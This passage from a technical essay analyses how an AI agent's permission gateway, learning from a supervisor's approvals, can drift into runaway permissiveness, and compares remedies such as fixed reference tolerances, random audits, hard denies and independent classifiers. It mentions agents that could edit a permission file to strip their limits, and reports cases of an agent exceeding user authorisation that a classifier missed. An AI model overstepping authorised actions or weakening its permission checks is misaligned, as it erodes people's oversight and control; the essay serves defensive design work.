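Their proof assumes that the influence of past treatment fades at a steady rate, which excludes effects that accumulate or persist. Runaway permissiveness would accumulate, and a standing permission that a developer grants during an adaptive period could persist through every later period. Alternation is therefore better suited to detecting temporary effects such as fatigue than a lasting rise in tolerance.

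Running the experiment on many supervisors at once improves precision. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) describes designs that balance the treatments across units while allowing for carry-over. If half of the supervisors start with the adaptive gateway and half with the frozen one, a new version of the agent released mid-trial will reach both groups at the same time.

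### What records can show without an experiment

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that records from a model without randomness are, in general, not enough to identify how its predictions affect outcomes. Such a model gives the same prediction to every case with the same features. If a gateway always predicts 95% for a particular install, no record shows how the supervisor would have behaved had it predicted 60%. The company then cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the action itself, however many records it keeps.

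They identify three exceptions. The simplest is a model that already contains some randomness, perhaps because its designers added noise to protect privacy. In their simulations with census data, even a little noise was enough, although they had 200,000 training examples.

Another exception arises when the model is more complex than the pattern it predicts. If a supervisor's caution rises in a straight line with the number of files an action changes, but the gateway's predictions follow a curve, a matching curve in the supervisor's later behaviour would suggest that the gateway influenced it. This argument fails if the supervisor's caution already followed a curve before the gateway influenced it, and in practice nobody knows its true shape.

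The third exception applies when a model's output jumps between separate categories, as a gateway's does at its cut-offs. If later behaviour differs sharply between nearly identical actions just below and just above the upper cut-off, the gateway's decision is the likely cause. The supervisor gives no answer about the actions above that cut-off, so researchers would need later anchors of the same kind. Without further assumptions, the result would apply only near the cut-off. Like noise on single actions, this method would also miss a change that affected both sides equally.

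All three methods require a record of every prediction, so a company that keeps only the approvals and denials cannot use these methods later. Storing each prediction alongside the action takes very few resources.

### Later tests and their limits

More recent detectors again rely on intervention. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) divide cases into groups, impose one prediction on each group regardless of what a model would predict, and swap the predictions after a fixed period. They check whether the mix of incoming cases changes along with the imposed predictions. In simulations, this usually distinguished feedback from other kinds of drift, with false alarms in up to 20% of runs. A standard detector that checks for rising errors never found the feedback, which can instead reduce a model's errors.

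The method failed completely on credit card records in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class, and harmful agent actions may be at least as rare. It also worked less well when a model had already brought the data to a stable state. Because the method imposes predictions without regard to risk, a gateway could use it only on actions that are safe to allow and acceptable to block.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign predictions entirely at random and compare the outcomes. If the outcome occurs at rates a and b in two groups, their estimate of the number of cases needed in each is

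N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

The formula gives a sample size at which the average result only just reaches statistical significance, so a study of that size would miss a real effect about half the time. For denial rates of 17% and 5%, the formula gives 52, but an 80% chance of detection requires 105.

An effect too small to detect with a given budget lies in what is called a "region of indistinguishability". If each group has 105 supervisors who each give one anchor answer, a fall in the denial rate from 17% would be too small to detect unless the rate reached about 8% or lower.

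In their only test on real outcomes, they checked whether an item's position on a fashion website affected clicks, using records in which the site had placed items at random. They found a statistically significant but tiny effect in the complete data for men's clothing. They detected it in 9% of random samples of 10,000 records and in 52% of samples of 100,000. A gateway's influence on its supervisor could be much stronger, but a short trial could also miss it if it built up through many small changes.

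## Which designs keep the loop stable, and what do they cost?

The strongest protection comes from keeping some limits fixed whatever the supervisor clicks, and from judging danger by something other than approvals. Slower learning mostly delays the problem. Nobody has tested any of these designs on real supervisors under a gateway that learns from them, so the evidence for each comes from mathematics, simulations and products that work differently.

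### Slower learning

A gateway can learn more slowly by updating rarely, or by moving its estimate only part of the way towards the tolerance it has just observed. Both give people time to notice a drift, but neither stops a runaway. In the one-number gateway with s = 1.2, the supervisor's tolerance stays above the estimate, so every update raises the estimate, however small the step. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that once the response strength reaches γ/β, gradual updating can fail to reach a stable point whatever the step sizes. The designer could make the estimate stop by shrinking the steps fast enough, but only at an arbitrary value, because the gateway would have stopped learning.

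With a weaker response, the timing of updates affects how quickly the loop settles. In a simulation equivalent to the one-number gateway with T₀ = 10, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared updating after every observation with updating after each batch. Batching did better when the response was strong but worse when it was weak.

Rare updates also make the response easier to measure. Hardt shows that three successive estimates are enough in theory. When s is 0.5, the estimates are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the changes are 0.5 and 0.25, and their ratio is s. An operator could calculate this ratio after two updates and freeze a gateway whose ratio was above 1. But an error of 0.1 in the last estimate would change the ratio to 0.3 or 0.7, and any improvement in the agent between updates would look like a response from the supervisor.

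In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (September 2026), Farina and Perdomo present a method that finds stable points with few deployments. It deploys a model, uses the resulting data to work out which way the loss slopes, and discards the part of the remaining range that the slope rules out. For a single number, this means repeatedly halving the range. With s = 0.9 and T₀ = 1, the stable point is 10. A search between 0 and 16 tries 8, then 12, then 10, reaching the stable point on the third deployment. Plain retraining from 1 takes 43 rounds to get within 0.1 of it. The search would need at most seven deployments to get that close, wherever the stable point lay between 0 and 16.

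The method requires no assumptions about how people respond, and Farina and Perdomo prove that it needs close to the fewest possible deployments when high accuracy is required. It generally returns a random mixture of models, so a gateway might let an action run on Monday and refer the same action to a supervisor on Tuesday. If the response is weak enough to meet the usual condition for convergence, averaging the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

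This method is a poor fit for one supervisor. The search above begins by deploying an estimate of 8 to somebody whose original tolerance was 1, so it tests very permissive settings on real work. The number of deployments also grows with the number of parameters. For a gateway with 13 weights, like the *Hedwig* prototype, an error of 1% would take about 60 deployments, ignoring constant factors. If each had to last a month so that the supervisor could adjust, the search would take five years. Farina and Perdomo leave open whether the method extends to people with memory. When the response is strong enough for a runaway, the search can end at the most permissive setting allowed, just as plain retraining can.

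Slow learning also delays corrections. A developer who has just read about a poisoned package should not have to wait for next month's update before the gateway stops running installs. A sensible compromise is to learn from denials immediately and from approvals slowly, though mistaken denials will then cause extra prompts.

### A fixed reference tolerance

Designers can instead penalise the gateway for moving away from a reference tolerance, R. It then minimises

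(T − θ)² + ρ(θ − R)²

where ρ is the strength of the pull. The loop settles at

θ = (T₀ + ρR)/(1 + ρ − s)

provided that |s| is below 1 + ρ. Hardt proves this for a pull towards zero, which on Ou's scale is an even chance of approval and so amounts to a pull towards asking. In this model, a strong enough pull stops any runaway.

The table uses T₀ = 1 and a reference of 1.

| Response strength s | Estimate without a pull | Estimate with ρ = 1 | Supervisor's actual tolerance with ρ = 1 |
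|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1.2 | Runs away | 2.5 | 4.0 |

This design makes the gateway less accurate. When s is 0.8, the gateway underestimates its supervisor by two-thirds of a unit. For an action one unit riskier than the one in the table, it would predict a 75% chance of approval when the true chance is 91%, and would keep sending prompts that look pointless to the supervisor.

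In *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025) score a model on the data that would exist if no model were in use, and find that the best strength for the pull grows in proportion to the strength of the response. In the one-number gateway with a pull towards zero, the equivalent is to set ρ equal to s, which makes the estimate settle at exactly T₀.

Nobody knows s. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) notes the same problem with its own correction, which requires good estimates of quantities that designers rarely have. A rough guess still helps, since with ρ = 0.5 and a true s of 0.8, the estimate settles at 1.43 instead of 5. But if the developer's response is 0.8 for package installs and 0.2 for test deployments, the same pull leaves the gateway too permissive about installs, at 1.43, and too strict about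 deployments, at 0.77. Cyffers and colleagues likewise find that a single pull can cancel the effect completely only when every feature responds equally.

A pull also weakens the incentive to make supervisors more tolerant. At s = 0.8, a reward for permissiveness shifts the settled estimate a fifth as much with a pull of ρ = 0.8 as it does without one.

Somebody has to choose the reference, and the rules for revising it matter as much as its starting value. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies a similar choice in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own prompt. If a rule compares each revision only with the current version and permits a small loss on any kind of task, the losses can add up until one kind of task has lost most of its score. Comparing each revision with the starting version limits the total loss to about what a single revision may lose. In the paper's experiments,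 a system with no check on separate kinds of task did much worse on at least one of them in 13 of 30 runs, even as its average score rose. This never happened when the rule compared the score on each kind of task with its starting value or its best value so far, but these stricter rules accepted fewer revisions.

For a gateway, this is a reason not to reset the reference to whatever the supervisor now tolerates. Suppose a company reviews the reference every quarter and allows a rise of 0.3 each time. Each rise looks harmless, but an action with a 16% approval rate at the start of the year has a 58% approval rate by the end.

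The supervisor can reasonably set the reference when only their own work is at risk, but their employer should have a say when an approved command could leak customers' records. Either way, they should choose it before a project starts, not in the middle of a run of prompts, and raise it only with evidence that the agent has become safer. Never changing the reference would also be wrong. If a better agent justifies raising T₀ from 1 to 1.5, a gateway with s = 0.5, ρ = 1 and a fixed reference raises its estimate by only 0.33.

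People also have a right to change their minds. A supervisor who becomes stricter should be able to lower the reference at once, without giving reasons. Raising it could require a deliberate decision, based on a list of the actions that would start to run unattended.

### Correcting for uneven questions

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction for systems that go looking for their own data. If police visit a neighbourhood on 90% of days, the system discards 90% of the crimes they find there. If they visit the other neighbourhood on 10% of days, it discards 10% of those. Let p be the share of patrols sent to neighbourhood A, and let λ be the chance of finding a crime on a visit. The chance of adding a record on a given day is then

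for A: p × λ(A) × (1 − p)

for B: (1 − p) × λ(B) × p

If p is the chance that a patrol goes to the first of two neighbourhoods, the expected number of new records from each contains the same factor, p(1 − p), so records build up in proportion to the crime rates, wherever the patrols go. In the Oakland simulation, the uncorrected urn sent nearly every patrol to one neighbourhood, while the corrected urn approached the correct share of 57%. Ensign and colleagues also filtered the data going into a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program. Its predictions then fluctuated noisily around the correct share.

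Approvals need a different version because a gateway estimates an approval rate, while the urn counts incidents. Asking about installs twice as often doubles both approvals and denials, so the rate stays the same. Bias appears when the gateway treats a group of actions as one kind but asks about some of them more often than others. The usual remedy is to weight each answer by one divided by the probability of asking. Ensign and colleagues describe this as a close relative of their own remedy.

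Imagine 1,000 package installs, of which 900 are of well-known packages and 100 are of obscure ones. The developer would approve 98% of the first group and 60% of the second. If the gateway asks about one in 20 of the well-known installs and every obscure one, about 72% of the answers are approvals. Weighting the answers gives the true overall approval rate of 94%.

In this example the correction makes the gateway more permissive. If the gateway applied the 94% to all installs, they would all pass a cut-off of 0.9, and it would run the obscure packages too. So the gateway needs to separate the two groups even when the average is correct.

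Weighting has other drawbacks. When the gateway prompts the supervisor about one action in 20, each answer counts 20 times, including careless ones. Weighting cannot correct for actions that have no chance of a prompt. It also depends on sound answers. If the supervisor's tolerance has drifted, the weighted answers accurately estimate the drifted tolerance.

Ensign and colleagues leave crimes reported by residents at full weight, because patrols did not generate those reports. Complaints to a gateway also arrive unprompted, but they are disproportionately about blocked work, and giving them full weight would carry that bias into what the gateway learns.

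### Random questions about allowed actions

The gateway can get the missing answers by asking about a random share of the actions it would otherwise run unattended. For example, the counting gateway wrongly allowed test deployments after nine lucky approvals, although the developer would deny one in five. That mistake is permanent unless the gateway asks random questions, in which case the first denial is usually enough to bring the prompts back. The table assumes that the gateway runs 170 actions a day unattended.

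| Share of allowed actions asked about | Extra prompts per day | Average deployments before the first denial | Unwanted deployments that run meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 500 | 99 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 100 | 19 |
| 20% | 34 | 25 | 4 |

At a rate of 20%, the random questions would more than double a workload of 30 prompts a day. That matters because in Turan's simulation of a tiring supervisor, too many referrals let more danger through. An agent working overnight would also stop at a random harmless step and wait for somebody to wake up.

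The gateway could make its questions less of a burden in several ways. It could ask after an action whether the developer would have allowed it, which corrects the estimate without delaying the work but comes too late to prevent that mistake. It could ask more often about actions that would do more damage, and weight the answers accordingly. It could also replace some of its usual questions with random ones, keeping the total the same. Ou's simulated gateway predicted its supervisor no worse when it chose all its questions at random.

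Random questions give supervisors regular chances to revise their trust, but a long record of approvals can delay the effect of their new answers. Suppose a developer has approved 200 installs and denied none, and now wants to refuse 90% of them. If the counting gateway asks about a random 5% of installs, it needs about 24 answers before its approval estimate drops below the cut-off, which takes roughly 480 installs. Discounting old answers would shorten this delay, and a button marked "ask me about this again" would end it immediately.

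The questions do not correct a supervisor who has become too tolerant, because the same supervisor answers them. A run of easy approvals may even make the supervisor slightly more tolerant.

### Limits that approvals cannot change

Some products have actions that no history of approvals can unlock. Claude Code's auto mode has "hard denies", which include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. According to Anthropic, the classifier is designed never to approve these. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. A user who wants a hard-denied action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

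Auto mode sets another such limit by suspending over-broad allow rules, including those for commands that run a package manager's scripts. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, still apply. Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete", since a command with a harmless name can run almost anything.

The permission settings need protection, or an agent could remove every other limit by editing one file. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents may edit files in the user's project folders without a prompt. At its "approve" level, they must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because doing so could change their permissions. Agents also need confirmation to submit a computing job, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands.

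Designers can also restrict what a single approval does. In *SkillGuard* (2026), a permission system for add-on agent skills, choosing "allow this session" stops repeated prompts but leaves the permitted files and services unchanged. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) sets a broader requirement for agents that call outside tools. The gateway may learn from the supervisor's answers to ask less often, but it must never silently allow a call that the explicit policy does not cover. An explicit policy can still grow too permissive as the answers accumulate, but people can read it and see what has changed.

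A rule that never approves works however tired or tolerant the supervisor is. A rule that always asks is much weaker because it still depends on the supervisor, and even early in a session only about 17% of Anthropic's testers denied the planted command.

Prohibitions are sometimes wrong, and people get round them. A developer may have a good reason to publish code, and the quickest way to do so is to switch modes, which also restores the broad allow rules. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A one-time exception for a single action would let the developer publish without removing the other protections.

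Limits work best when they are few and cover damage that nobody can undo, but tolerance can still rise underneath them.

### Outcomes and independent judgement

The most direct way to break the loop is to stop using approvals as evidence of safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approval requirements based on data about the agent's past performance. A gateway could check for damage after actions run, or have a separate model or person judge the actions. Auto mode already relies on a classifier that doesn't learn a user's tolerance, and it stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers did.

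The new judge also makes errors. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it might treat an earlier approval of a similar action as permission for this one. Approvals can therefore influence even a judge that isn't trained on them.

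Designers also have to choose how permissive the judge should be. The classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of those cases and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a second, more careful stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If the company keeps adjusting this balance in response to complaints, and most complaints are about blocks, its engineers, rather than the supervisors, could gradually make the judge more permissive. The same classifier also serves every user, so a blind spot affects them all.

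*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that model judges drift when the model, the interpretation of its instructions or the mix of cases changes, and that fixed rules drift when a policy or the format of the records changes. It recommends audits, which need not cover every action. An auditor who checks a random sample without seeing the supervisor's answers would also provide some of the independent evidence that the gateway lacks.

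Outcomes have the advantage of being facts, but serious harm is rare and often hidden. If 30,000 actions cause no harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. At 200 actions a day, collecting that evidence takes 150 days. If people notice only a tenth of the harm, it takes about four years. Blocked actions have no outcomes to learn from. A gateway rewarded for a low rate of recorded harm would also benefit when harm goes unrecorded.

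Independent evidence can keep the loop stable without replacing approvals entirely. Suppose a share w of each new estimate comes from an independent assessment and the rest from the supervisor's observed tolerance. The loop then settles if (1 − w)|s| is below 1. With s = 1.2, a share of just over 17% is enough. The independent assessment acts like a pull towards a reference tolerance, except that the reference moves when the evidence about danger changes.

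Hardt's analysis of language models trained partly on their own output shows how old data can slow the correction of errors. If 10% of each round's data is fresh and the model trains only on that round, its initial error falls by 90% in 22 rounds. If it also trains on all the earlier data, the same improvement takes on the order of ten billion rounds. A gateway with a good independent source should therefore give old approvals less weight over time.

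This approach gives up some of the personal fit that made an adaptive gateway attractive. An outcome can't show that a developer dislikes having files renamed, because renaming them does no damage. Approvals are good evidence of such preferences, so a gateway could first use independent evidence to decide which actions are harmless, then use approvals to decide which of those to run.

### Matching remedies to channels

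None of these designs deals fully with selection, response and the incentive to make supervisors more tolerant, so a gateway needs a combination.

| Remedy | Selection | Response | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower learning | Makes lucky runs less likely to end the prompts | Delays a runaway without preventing it | Little effect |
| Fixed reference tolerance | Keeps more actions in the ask region | Can stop a runaway if the pull is strong enough | Reduces the gain from permissiveness |
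| Weighting answers by the chance of asking | Corrects uneven questions, but not missing ones | No effect | No effect |
| Random questions about allowed actions | Exposes mistaken approvals | Reveals when a supervisor has become stricter, but may raise tolerance slightly | No effect |
| Limits outside learning | Contain the damage from mistaken approvals | Cap what extra tolerance can unlock | Cap the gain |
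| Outcomes or independent judgement | Can catch mistaken approvals, but not mistaken blocks if based on outcomes alone | Cuts or weakens the link from tolerance to permissions | Removes the gain from approvals, but may reward unrecorded harm |
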